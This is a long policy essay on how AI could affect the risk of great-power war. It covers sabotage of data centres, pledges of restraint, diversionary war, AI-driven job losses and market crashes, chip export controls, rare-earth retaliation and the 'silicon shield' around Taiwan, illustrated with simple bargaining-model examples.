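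RAND's recent proposals emphasise protection, perhaps because it does not depend on identifying the attacker. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict without disrupting progress. They draw on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's strategy also centres on resilience, with backup systems and much better cybersecurity.

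Protecting data centres could also provoke an attack, a risk that the nuclear comparison can obscure. Unlike protected missile silos, which help a state to retaliate, protected data centres help it to pull further ahead. In the model, protection lowers the benefit of attacking, but a rival that can no longer slow the leader with minor sabotage might consider a larger attack, or might attack before the protection is complete. Delaney points out that supporters of mutual sabotage would instead want remote data centres that an enemy could disable without killing many people, and security loose enough for rivals to see what is going on.

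Mazarr would therefore combine resilience with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for a pledge to solve the problem, but thinks other measures could build on it. Compliance would be easier to judge than with a promise about software, since an obvious attack would break the pledge, although covert sabotage would again be hard to identify.

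### Whether a leading state can prove its restraint

A pledge not to attack binds the state that fears falling behind. The leader would also have to convince its rival that it won't abuse its power later. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this and identify two difficulties. The "power shift problem" is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may be trivial once AI has made it much richer and stronger. The "type shift problem" is that intentions change. An honest promise from one president does not bind the next, and even the same president may behave differently with overwhelming power.

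Simply spending money to show good intentions would not work. An aggressive government would spend it too, because it has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack until it is strong enough to dominate. Public promises put a country's reputation at risk, but American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to China, and a dominant country might not care what others thought. A more direct incentive would be a deposit that the United States gets back only if it keeps its word. The deposit would have to be worth more than world domination, though, and nobody has tried anything like it.

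Another option is to build AI that refuses to help attack another country's sovereignty. Developers already publish documents describing how their models should behave, and the United States could require them to include this principle. Patell and Guest think this would be a useful signal even if officials could bypass it fairly easily. It is much weaker as a guarantee, because developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply remove its restrictions. A rival would also have to be sure that there was no secret model without these restrictions. Even a model that followed the principle might invent something harmless that the armed forces later turned into a weapon.

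These objections are not decisive, because the rival only has to be less afraid, not completely sure of its safety. Patell and Guest list three things it may doubt: that AI can bring overwhelming power, that the United States will get that power, and that the United States would abuse it. If a rival gives each of the first two an 80% chance, and abuse an 80% chance if both happen, the chance of all three is 51%. That is well above the 26% that led to war in the example of a 30-point fall. If American restraint halved the chance of abuse to 40%, the chance of all three would fall to just under 26%. The rival would still think abuse quite likely but would no longer have a good reason to attack.

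Washington would also have to control how its companies look to other countries. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. A rival may therefore react to a company's boast about superintelligence as if it were government policy. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and firms agree on ways to tell military AI from civilian AI, such as distinct hardware or watermarks that others can check. This would help most if governments kept their military projects on the marked hardware, but a government planning to abuse its lead would have good reason to run them elsewhere.

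Restraint in weapons may be more convincing than restraint in AI. A government whose nuclear weapons are sure to survive an attack has much less to fear from a rival's better models. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning. It could do so again by limiting missile interceptors in orbit or by keeping its attack submarines out of the waters where Chinese missile submarines patrol. China could observe the limit on interceptors directly and might detect submarines that entered those waters. Neither measure would reassure a leadership that mainly feared economic decline or subversion at home, but both would make it harder to believe that losing the AI race meant losing everything.

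## Job losses, financial crashes and conflict abroad

AI could also raise the risk of war by damaging a great power's economy. If it replaced workers faster than they could find other jobs, millions of people might lose their incomes while the companies using it prospered. If AI instead earned less than investors had hoped, it could cause a financial crash. Share prices would fall, companies would stop building data centres, and lenders would lose money. Economies usually recover from a crash within a few years, but job losses caused by AI could last longer because employers would have little reason to rehire people whose work it does more cheaply.

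Either shock might lead to war in several ways. An unpopular leader might start a conflict abroad to win back support. Angry voters or ambitious officers might bring to power a government more willing to use force. A country in trouble might raise tariffs and neglect its allies, which would leave it with less trade to lose in a war and make its promises to defend others less credible. Or a rival might decide that the country was too poor and divided to respond, and seize something it had long wanted.

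Trade could also decline without a crisis. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which robots take over mining, manufacturing and farming, so that states need less from one another and diplomacy through trade becomes less effective. *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace*, a study of deadly disputes between states from 1885 to 1992, finds that economically important trade made such disputes substantially less likely. Trade also lets a government show that it cares about a dispute without fighting, by giving up trade it values. But so far AI has increased trade. The economist Jason Furman finds in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that most spending on American data centres goes on imports, including chips made in Taiwan.

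### Starting a war to stay in power

Leaders start diversionary wars to draw attention away from trouble at home, relying on people to rally behind a government that is fighting foreigners. Fearon's bargaining model gives an idea of how strong this motive has to be. In the earlier example of a prize worth 100 and war losses of 20 for each side, both sides prefer any split between 30 and 70 to fighting. Suppose one leader would also personally gain $b$ from a war. That leader wants at least $30 + b$, and the other side will still concede up to 70, so a deal is possible unless $b$ is more than 40, the two sides' combined losses. If the leader does not care about the country's losses, $b$ only has to be more than 20 to rule out a deal.

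War between nuclear powers would do so much harm that few personal benefits to a leader could outweigh it. A leader who wanted to distract the public from problems at home would do better to pick a weak opponent, and that would lead to a great-power war only if another great power defended the opponent.

Political scientists have looked for diversion since the 1980s, mostly by checking whether states start more disputes when their economies or leaders are doing badly. Some studies found signs of it among American, British and Israeli leaders. But *The Limits of Diversion* (Fravel 2010) describes two decades of statistical results as mixed and often contradictory.

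Two studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about diversion. *War and the Reelection Motive* (Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder, 2013) examined 48 democracies with term limits and found that recessions made leaders more likely to start a dispute only if they could run again, as the theory predicts. It also found that leaders in their final term started more disputes in general, so a term limit does not guarantee restraint. *Peace through Insecurity* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2003) found that leaders became less likely to start a crisis as their risk of losing office rose.

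The form of government may explain some of the disagreement. In *Democracy and Diversion*, Brulé and Williams (2009) argue that coalition parties share the blame for a poor economy, which gives the head of government less reason to seek conflict abroad. They also think it matters whether the leader can get economic measures through the legislature. If they are right, a president who takes all the blame for job losses but cannot pass a relief bill would be especially tempted to seek conflict abroad.

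Potential targets can also anticipate that a leader in trouble at home might start a conflict. Fordham (2005), in *Strategic conflict avoidance and the diversionary use of force*, used two databases of events between the United States and its rivals to test whether those rivals avoid conflict when American leaders are in trouble at home, and found qualified support. Such caution would hide diversion in the statistics. Suppose rivals normally give a leader 20 openings for a conflict and the leader takes one in ten, which makes two conflicts. If a leader in trouble takes one in five, but cautious rivals give only ten openings, there are still two conflicts.

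Fordham's finding is also weak evidence against the fear that rivals will take advantage of a country in crisis. But a rival could avoid provoking American forces directly and still take something it thought the United States would not fight for. These studies provide little evidence about how willing a great power would be to fight another, because most of the disputes they cover are threats, shows of force or small clashes.

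### Argentina in 1982

Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in April 1982 is the standard example of diversionary war. The military government was unpopular, prices were more than doubling every year, and police had broken up a large union protest in Buenos Aires three days before the landing. Crowds then cheered the invasion. Britain, a nuclear power, sent a fleet and retook the islands. About 900 people died in the war.

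Diversionary theory should explain this case easily, which is why Fravel chose it as a test, along with Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974. He found little support for the theory in either. *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?* (Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino, 2019) uses documents that Argentina declassified in 2012, including secret testimony that the three members of the junta and the officers who planned the operation gave under oath within a year of the war. The paper concludes that the testimony contradicts the diversionary account.

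The testimony alone is not very convincing, since these men were explaining a lost war to an official inquiry and had good reason to deny starting it to stay in power. The timing is better evidence, because the navy began planning a landing in December 1981, more than three months before the union protest. However, the government was already unpopular when the planning began.

Schenoni and colleagues instead blame Argentina's long decline. They draw on prospect theory, the psychological theory that people take bigger risks to avoid or recover a loss than to make a gain. Given a choice between a certain loss of 50 and a 60% chance of losing 100, many people choose the gamble, although it loses more on average. The junta saw the islands as lost territory, and its few members were cut off from the diplomats and intelligence officers who might have corrected their judgement.

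If this is right, an economic shock could be dangerous even in a country whose leaders need not worry about elections. Chinese leaders regard Taiwan as lost territory, Vladimir Putin talks about parts of Ukraine in the same way, and in both countries very few people decide whether to go to war. A slump that convinced these leaders their country was declining might make them readier to gamble, even if it didn't hurt their popularity.

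Argentina's defeat in the Falklands in 1982 should discourage other governments from using war to distract from unrest at home. The junta's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, lost power within days of the surrender. Oakes concludes in *Diversionary War*, from this and other cases, that diversion is at best an ineffective way to manage unrest. Even the winner's political gain is uncertain, because scholars disagree about whether the war or an improving economy revived Margaret Thatcher's popularity.

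### What the Depression changed

The Great Depression is the usual example of how dangerous an economic collapse can be. In Germany unemployment reached about six million, and the Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932. Historians widely agree that the Nazis could hardly have come to power without the Depression, but few think it was enough by itself. The party had already begun to lose votes when conservative politicians persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor in January 1933.

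By 1939 rearmament had left Germany short of workers, so Hitler did not go to war to distract the unemployed. The historian Tim Mason argued that the strain of rearmament created a domestic crisis that pushed Hitler towards war that year. Richard Overy rejected this, and historians still disagree.

In Japan, a collapse in silk prices ruined many farming families and strengthened officers who wanted an empire. The army seized Manchuria in September 1931 without the government's approval. But the army had ambitions there before the Depression. In 1928, Japanese officers had assassinated the Chinese warlord who ruled the region.

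Elsewhere the Depression turned countries inward. Americans elected Franklin Roosevelt, whose first concern was recovery, and from 1935 Congress passed neutrality laws to keep the country out of foreign wars. Britain put off rearmament partly to save money. Tariffs and falling demand cut the value of world trade by roughly two-thirds. The mix of aggressive and inward-looking governments was probably worse than either kind alone, because Germany and Japan met little resistance at first.

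### The slower effect on who governs

Burdette and his colleagues at RAND doubt that upheaval at home would directly cause a major war, because they expect crisis management, deterrence and institutions to hold leaders back. The evidence that leaders start wars to distract from trouble at home is weak, which supports their view. Their reasons are less convincing if the shock works more slowly, as it did in Germany, because deterrence and crisis management depend on leaders' judgement, and an economic shock can change who the leaders are.

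Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies over 140 years for *Going to Extremes* (2016). After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by 30% on average, for example from 10% to 13%. They found no similar effect after ordinary recessions or severe shocks that were not financial. This suggests that a crash in which banks failed would do more to bring nationalists to power than job losses would, although no technology in those 140 years could replace as many office workers at once as AI might.

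Domestic pressure can also influence a great power's policy for years without its leaders making any single decision to divert attention from problems at home. Jack Levy's review *Domestic Politics and War* (1988) discusses the historian Fritz Fischer, who gave great weight to Germany's social and economic conditions in explaining its part in causing the First World War.

A small increase in risk can matter more than a large one if it lasts longer. At 80,000 Hours' adjusted rate of 0.8% a year, the chance of a major great-power war over ten years is 7.7%. If a two-year slump doubled the yearly risk while it lasted, by tempting leaders to divert attention from the economy, the ten-year chance would be 9.2%. If the slump instead brought in a government that raised the yearly risk by half for the following eight years, the ten-year chance would be 10.7%.

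The new government might also lower the risk. Many nationalist parties dislike foreign commitments, and a country that brings its troops home is less likely to get into a fight by accident. But a rival may overestimate how far the country has withdrawn from foreign affairs, or how much a crash has raised the cost of war for it, and so demand more than the country will concede.

### Jobs and markets at the end of 2026

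Neither shock has happened on anything like this scale. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). In the Depression it reached about 25%. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force shrank by a million over the year. The number of unemployed people fell by about as much, so the lower rate does not mean that more people found work. But an economist quoted by Carbonaro points to an ageing workforce and immigration, not AI, as the limits on the supply of workers, and Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add jobs.

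Young workers may be doing worse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no widespread job losses in payroll records for millions of Americans up to June 2026. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations, mainly because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The economists call these results early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI was the cause. The gap narrows when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* similarly reports that job advertisements began to decline faster in exposed occupations in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, as interest rates rose.

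Other studies have found no effect on unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026, even when they included people who said they wanted a job but were not classed as unemployed. Yale's Budget Lab found no link between AI use and employment or unemployment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Employment in exposed occupations can still fall without raising unemployment, because a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop. Many such disappointments could affect elections, but they are much less destabilizing than mass unemployment.

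A financial shock looks closer. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that chip companies' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Investors have a lot more to lose. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than \$3 trillion to future spending, mostly for AI, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than \$3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). Some of this is for leases of up to 30 years.

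The direct effect on the American economy is smaller than one might expect from these sums. Furman estimates that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. If all of that disappeared in one year, growth of 2% would fall to 1.4%. By comparison, American output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933.

A crash would raise the risk of war only if it spread from shares to banks and other lenders, and kept unemployment high for long enough to change governments or break alliances. The dot-com crash of 2000 did neither, although the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value. The crisis of 2008 did spread to the banks, and American unemployment reached 10%. Nationalist parties later gained votes in many countries, but no great powers went to war with each other. How companies pay for the boom therefore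 matters more than share prices. The Next Web reports that Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in, so they have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings. The more they borrow, the more of the losses from a crash would fall on lenders.

### Growth and peace

If AI makes countries richer without a crash, it might reduce conflict. Rendall and colleagues describe the hope that growth will ease tensions, encourage political liberalisation and largely end scarcity as a source of conflict. The bargaining model supports part of this hope. Suppose each side has an economy worth 400 and war would destroy 5% of it, a loss of 20. If both economies double and the disputed prize is still worth 100, a war that destroys the same share would make each side lose 40, and the range of deals that both prefer to fighting widens from 30–70 to 10–90. Overconfidence would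 then rule out a deal only if each side put its chance of winning above 90%, up from 70%.

But growth may also increase what a state could gain from war. Richer states can afford larger armed forces and often want more influence, as China has during four decades of rapid growth. Growth can also be uneven, which gives a state that is falling behind a reason to attack. *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace* finds that democracy reduces conflict between two states only if the poorer one has an income of at least \$1,400 per person. AI could therefore reduce conflict between poor democracies by making them richer, but the United States, China and Russia passed that level long ago, and China and Russia are not democracies.

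The gains so far are also small. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large", and the greatest hopes that Rendall and colleagues describe depend on AGI. But even modest growth would give governments more tax revenue, and they could spend some of it on people who lose their jobs to AI. That would leave less anger for nationalists to exploit, and a government could do it without a rival's agreement.

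## Chips, export controls and Taiwan

Trade makes war more expensive, but a state can also fear losing that trade. The most important trade in AI is in advanced chips. Nearly all of them are made in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and since 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from getting the best ones.

### Where the chips come from

A country can steal a model or copy an algorithm much more easily than copy a chip factory. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) note in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that China has plenty of data and nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, but too little computing power. American companies such as Nvidia design almost all of the most powerful AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. In mid-2026 the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, put reliance on Taiwan for such components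 at over 90%.

TSMC is investing \$165 billion in Arizona, where it began making advanced chips in 2025. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick pointed out that those chips still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns a bare chip into a usable part. They doubted that the United States would gain any real independence from Taiwan's factories before 2030.

TSMC itself depends on foreign suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and it buys its light sources and optics from Germany. Most chip-design software is American, and many of the chemicals are Japanese. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) calls these "chokepoints", places where one company or country controls something that has no substitute. It also cites figures that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74% and China's at about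 15%. The Federal Reserve considers the data uncertain, but the gap is too wide to be only measurement error.

### The restrictions on each side

American policy has changed direction several times. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. In January 2026 the Trump administration began to consider some chip sales case by case, including those of Nvidia's H200. One condition, published in the Federal Register, is that a chip's shipments to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. By June, the administration had cleared H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies.

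A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been using chips they could not import by renting computing power from data centres abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. That is enough to run a fair-sized AI service, but the largest American data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips.

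Linked data centres count as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit by spreading a project across connected sites. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned users.

China's main means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and other products. It refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025 its exporters have needed licences for seven of them, including two used in magnets for missiles and electric cars. In October 2025 Beijing announced much broader controls, which for the first time covered foreign products containing Chinese rare earths.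 The United States had long done the same with chips. China suspended the new controls after a summit, and in November 2026 it extended the pause by two months, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

| Measure | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American chip controls | Advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China | In force, with some chips eligible case by case |
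| American remote-access rule | Chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| American "Affiliates Rule" | Exports to affiliates of blacklisted companies | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese licensing of April 2025 | Seven rare earths | In force |
| Chinese controls of October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some battery materials, and foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
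| Chinese ban on some minerals for the United States | Gallium, germanium and antimony | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |

China has extended its suspension of export restrictions on critical minerals to the US until January 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026), and the US has extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Each government is holding back some of its harshest measures while the other does the same, so for now their ability to hurt each other seems to restrain them both. But the truce may not last. Trump and Xi left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved when they met on 19 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes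 linger*, 2026), and China's commerce ministry has threatened to retaliate for the latest American restrictions (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026).

### Trade expectations theory

Liberal scholars of international relations argue that trade prevents war because states that fight lose the trade between them. Realists argue that dependence makes a state vulnerable and so more likely to fight. In *Economic Interdependence and War*, the political scientist Dale Copeland (1996) proposed that dependence makes a state less likely to fight if its leaders expect trade to continue, but more likely if they expect to be cut off.

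A simple model shows why. Let $V$ be the value to a state of having some supply instead of going without it. Let $q$ be the chance that the state will have the supply if it stays at peace, $s$ the chance that it will have it after a war, and $c$ everything else the state would lose by fighting. War is then worthwhile only if

$$(s - q)V > c.$$

Suppose $c$ is 40 and a war has a 60% chance of securing the supply.

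| | Expects trade to continue ($q$ = 90%) | Expects to be cut off ($q$ = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dependent state ($V$ = 100) | War loses 70 | War gains 10 |
| Less dependent state ($V$ = 20) | War loses 46 | War loses 30 |

Of the states in the table, the very dependent one has the most to lose from war as long as it trusts its suppliers to keep supplying it. If it loses that trust, it becomes the only one with a reason to attack. An embargo can therefore turn dependence from the strongest restraint on war into a motive for it.

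The theory applies to the United States too. A guest on the *Odd Lots* podcast episode *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* suggests that the United States, if worried about its supplies, might act more aggressively to secure raw materials in Africa. That would fall short of attacking China, and with enough time and money the United States could refine more rare earths itself.

The theory assumes that states seek security above all, not national honour or other goals, as Hu (2021) notes in a review of Copeland's later book. This limits how far it can explain a war over Taiwan, because a government that wants a territory for its own sake has a reason to fight that the formula leaves out. If the territory is worth $B$ to that government, war is worthwhile when $B + (s - q)V > c$.

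### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

Japan's attack on the United States is the best-known case that fits the theory. In 1941 Japan imported nearly all of its oil, about four-fifths of it from the United States. In July Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and Washington froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended the oil sales. Japan had at most two years of oil in reserve, and the navy would use it faster in a war. The nearest large source was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. In December Japan attacked American and British territory, and by March 1942 it had taken the Dutch oilfields.

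In the model's terms, $V$ was very high and $q$ had fallen almost to zero. But the embargo was a response to Japanese expansion. Japan had been at war with China since 1937, and its leaders might have recovered the oil trade by agreeing to withdraw, but they refused. The embargo therefore explains the timing of Japan's attack better than it explains why Japan wanted an empire. Japan also overestimated $s$. The captured wells were soon producing again, but American submarines sank so many tankers that by 1945 almost no oil was reaching Japan.

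A shortage of chips is less urgent than a shortage of oil. Ships burn oil and stop when it runs out, so each month of waiting left Japan weaker. Chips work for years, so a country that cannot buy new ones falls behind but can keep using those it has. Suppose China starts with a fifth as much computing power as the United States. If the American total doubled every year and China's stayed the same, China would have a fortieth as much after three years. That would alarm the Chinese government if it thought AI decisive, but the country's factories and armed forces would still be running, and it would have had three years to look for alternatives. China also makes its own chips, although they are less efficient.

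The biggest difference between oil and chips is that an oilfield keeps most of its value when captured, while a chip factory needs a constant supply of foreign parts, software and chemicals. Pham and Scholten argue that this dependence would make an invasion self-defeating. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan's Semiconductors are Irrelevant* adds that machines left idle for even a few days would gather dust and need extensive cleaning, and that a war would probably stop them for weeks.

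Even a well-prepared invader would struggle to replace every foreign input. If China had an independent 30% chance of replacing each of four essential inputs, it would have less than a 1% chance of replacing all four. With $s$ that low, capturing TSMC would not be a good reason to invade.

Pressure short of invasion might leave Taiwan's chip factories undamaged. Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* imagines Chinese forces turning ships and aircraft away from Taiwan until food and fuel run low. Representatives of China's state chip fund and its largest chipmaker then telephone TSMC's chairman. But foreign suppliers would still have to cooperate to keep the factories running. The United States could forbid its companies to service the factories' machines, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*.

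### Whether the "silicon shield" deters China

The idea that chips protect Taiwan is older than the AI boom. The Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *180 kilometers that shape the global economy* traces the term "silicon shield" to a 2001 book by Craig Addison. The argument holds only if China needs the chips, a war would cut them off, and Chinese leaders would give this loss serious weight against their political aims.

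A war over Taiwan would almost certainly cut off its chips. China needs them, though export controls have already reduced what it can buy. Pham and Scholten find that trade deters military conflict, but that the kind of goods traded matters more than the amount. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is consistent with this, because Russia could sell its oil and gas elsewhere. It is harder to find a government that wanted a war and gave it up because it would have lost a critical supply.

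The weakest premise concerns what Chinese leaders care about. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing wanted Taiwan before there was a chip industry and would want it just as much if the island were poor and agrarian. Global Taiwan Institute's *In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors Are Secondary* (2022) likewise traces the aim to the unfinished civil war, nationalism and the Communist Party's claim to rule. In the model, $B$ is large and does not depend on chips.

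American intelligence agencies seem to take a similar view. Their March 2026 annual assessment judges that Beijing has neither a plan to invade the island in 2027 nor a set date for unification, and that Chinese officials see a high risk that an invasion would fail, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) lists the factors that the assessment expects to influence a decision to attack: the readiness of China's forces, Taiwan's politics, and whether Beijing thinks the United States would intervene. Chips are not among them, but this is only modest evidence that they don't matter, because the list may be incomplete and chips could affect whether the United States intervenes.

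### What a war would cost

Two much-cited estimates of the economic losses from a conflict over Taiwan predate most of the AI boom. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war involving the United States would cost about \$10 trillion, or 10% of world output, in its first year. It assumed that fighting would stop Taiwan's chip exports, disrupt shipping across the region and lead the United States and its allies to restrict trade with China. Output would fall by about 40% in Taiwan, 17% in China and 7% in the United States. Bloomberg estimated that a blockade without a war would reduce world output by 5%, with China losing about 9% and the United States 3%.

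The consultancy Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade stopping all of Taiwan's trade would put more than \$2 trillion of economic activity at risk. This included as much as \$1.6 trillion in revenue that companies around the world would lose because they couldn't get Taiwanese chips. Rhodium left out sanctions and any military response, which is one reason its figure is so much lower than Bloomberg's. Companies now depend on AI chips far more than they did in 2022, so a new estimate would probably be higher.

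These figures suggest that China would suffer badly from a war even if it bought no chips from Taiwan, because it would lose so much other trade. Suppose war would cost China 200 in losses other than chips, the chips it wants are worth 30 to it, and it expects to get 80% of them if it stays at peace. Its total loss from war is then 224. If export controls cut the share of chips it expects to get to 20%, the total falls to 206, or by about 8%. Controls therefore reduce what China would lose from war only slightly, unless Beijing comes to value the chips far more highly.

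### Whether denying chips gives China a motive

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry that China might attack Taiwan for a different reason, to cut off the supply of chips to the United States. If Beijing believed that the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage from AI, it might decide that stopping production in Taiwan was the surest way to slow its rival. This would be a preventive war, with Taiwan's factories as the target instead of American data centres. China would also have a reason to attack sooner, because an attack would do less damage to the United States once Arizona could supply more of the chips American companies need.

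Such a plan makes sense only if Chinese leaders think AI will be decisive, if losing Taiwan's factories would hurt the United States much more than China, and if the relative gain would be worth a war. The first condition does not seem to hold now. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves expect politics to remain the main influence on Beijing's policy towards Taiwan.

Destroying Taiwan's factories would also improve China's relative computing power less than it might expect, because the chips already made would survive. On the figures that Pham and Scholten cite, the United States would still have about five times as much high-end computing power as China. If American computing power then stopped growing and China's grew by 40% a year, China would need almost five years to catch up. It would probably take longer, because factories in Arizona would still be producing some chips and China's own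 chipmakers would lose whatever foreign tools and materials they still buy.

The Hoover Institution argues for greater concern because, if Taiwan's factories never recovered, the world would have to rely on older kinds of chip, and China is on course to become the largest producer of those. Beijing would then gain influence over other countries even if it had captured nothing of use. But this benefit would be long-term, while the losses from a war would begin at once. It seems more likely to add to an existing desire for Taiwan than to be a sufficient reason to attack.

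### Whether the United States would still defend Taiwan

American dependence on Taiwan's chips gives Washington a reason to protect the island. According to Taiwan News, the US intelligence agencies' 2025 annual assessment warned that a conflict over Taiwan would disrupt access to trade and chip technology even if the United States stayed out. As production moves to Arizona, Beijing may notice that Washington has less reason to protect Taiwan.

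Some American officials have encouraged that worry. *Will America Tinker with Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"?* (Lomberg, 2025) describes how the Trump administration pressed Taiwan to move half of its chip production to the United States quickly or risk losing American military protection. Stimson reports a more recent demand for 40% by 2028, and says that some prominent Americans openly say the island's fate will not matter once enough production has moved.

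But moving chip production to the United States will be slow. The Stimson Center thinks the country would probably need decades to match Taiwan's cluster of suppliers and skilled workers, and that demand for chips will probably grow faster than American production. Its *All-In on AI* (2026) suggests that cooperation on AI chips could even deepen the American interest in Taiwan's security. The United States also had other reasons to care about the island. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to selling Taiwan defensive weapons, in 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) argues that chips don't justify a war with China.

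Moving chip production from Taiwan to the United States reduces what China could gain by cutting off America's chip supply, but it may also make American intervention less likely. Suppose the move cuts that gain from 20 to 5, and that China would lose 100 if America intervened. If the chance of intervention falls from 70% to 60%, China's expected loss from attacking falls by 10 while its gain falls by 15, so an attack becomes less attractive. If the chance falls to 50%, the expected loss falls by 20, and an attack becomes more attractive. American leaders' statements about Taiwan could therefore matter more than the number of factories built in Arizona, because a careless threat to abandon the island could quickly change Beijing's estimate of the chance of intervention.

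### Policies that would change expectations

Pham and Scholten want the United States to limit its controls to technology with direct military uses and to publish the conditions for lifting them. In Copeland's terms, this would raise China's estimate of $q$. They also point out that broad controls push China to make everything itself, after which the West would have nothing left to withhold.

One drawback of their proposal is that the chips that train a chatbot can also train software for weapons. They accept that someone who thinks a war is likely soon might reasonably prefer to keep the technological lead. China would also have to believe a promise to lift controls. Between July 2025 and November 2026, Washington lifted restrictions on chip-design software, allowed some H200 sales and then restricted remote access. Chinese planners would be unwise to count on any of these decisions lasting,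 so the changes may have encouraged China to become self-sufficient without denying it much in the meantime.

Self-sufficiency can also reduce the risk of war. In the earlier table, a state that expects to be cut off from a supply is less dangerous if it needs that supply less. This benefit is small for chips, since conquering Taiwan would not secure them anyway, but it could be larger if Beijing came to see the chip shortage as a threat to its survival.

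A longer truce could do more to change expectations. Copeland's theory is about what leaders expect over many years, and a two-month extension gives companies and planners almost no indication of whether they will be able to buy chips or magnets in five years. A multi-year agreement covering both chips and rare earths would be more reassuring, particularly if each side had to give long notice before imposing new restrictions.

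Washington could also make some penalties explicitly conditional on an attack on Taiwan. A threat to cut off chips deters China only if it is still getting some, so Washington would have to keep selling it chips that it would miss. The January rule allows for this, though its stated conditions cover American supply and security checks, not China's behaviour towards Taiwan.

On Taiwan, Pham and Scholten favour spreading chip production among allies over rebuilding the whole supply chain in the United States. They think a TSMC factory in Arizona does no harm as long as it still relies on Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals.

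Some Americans have proposed making Taiwan a less attractive target by threatening to destroy its chip factories if China invades. The Council on Foreign Relations objects that the factories would be useless to China without foreign support, so destroying them would add little. Chinese state media have already used the idea to tell people in Taiwan that the United States, their main protector, plans to wreck their economy.
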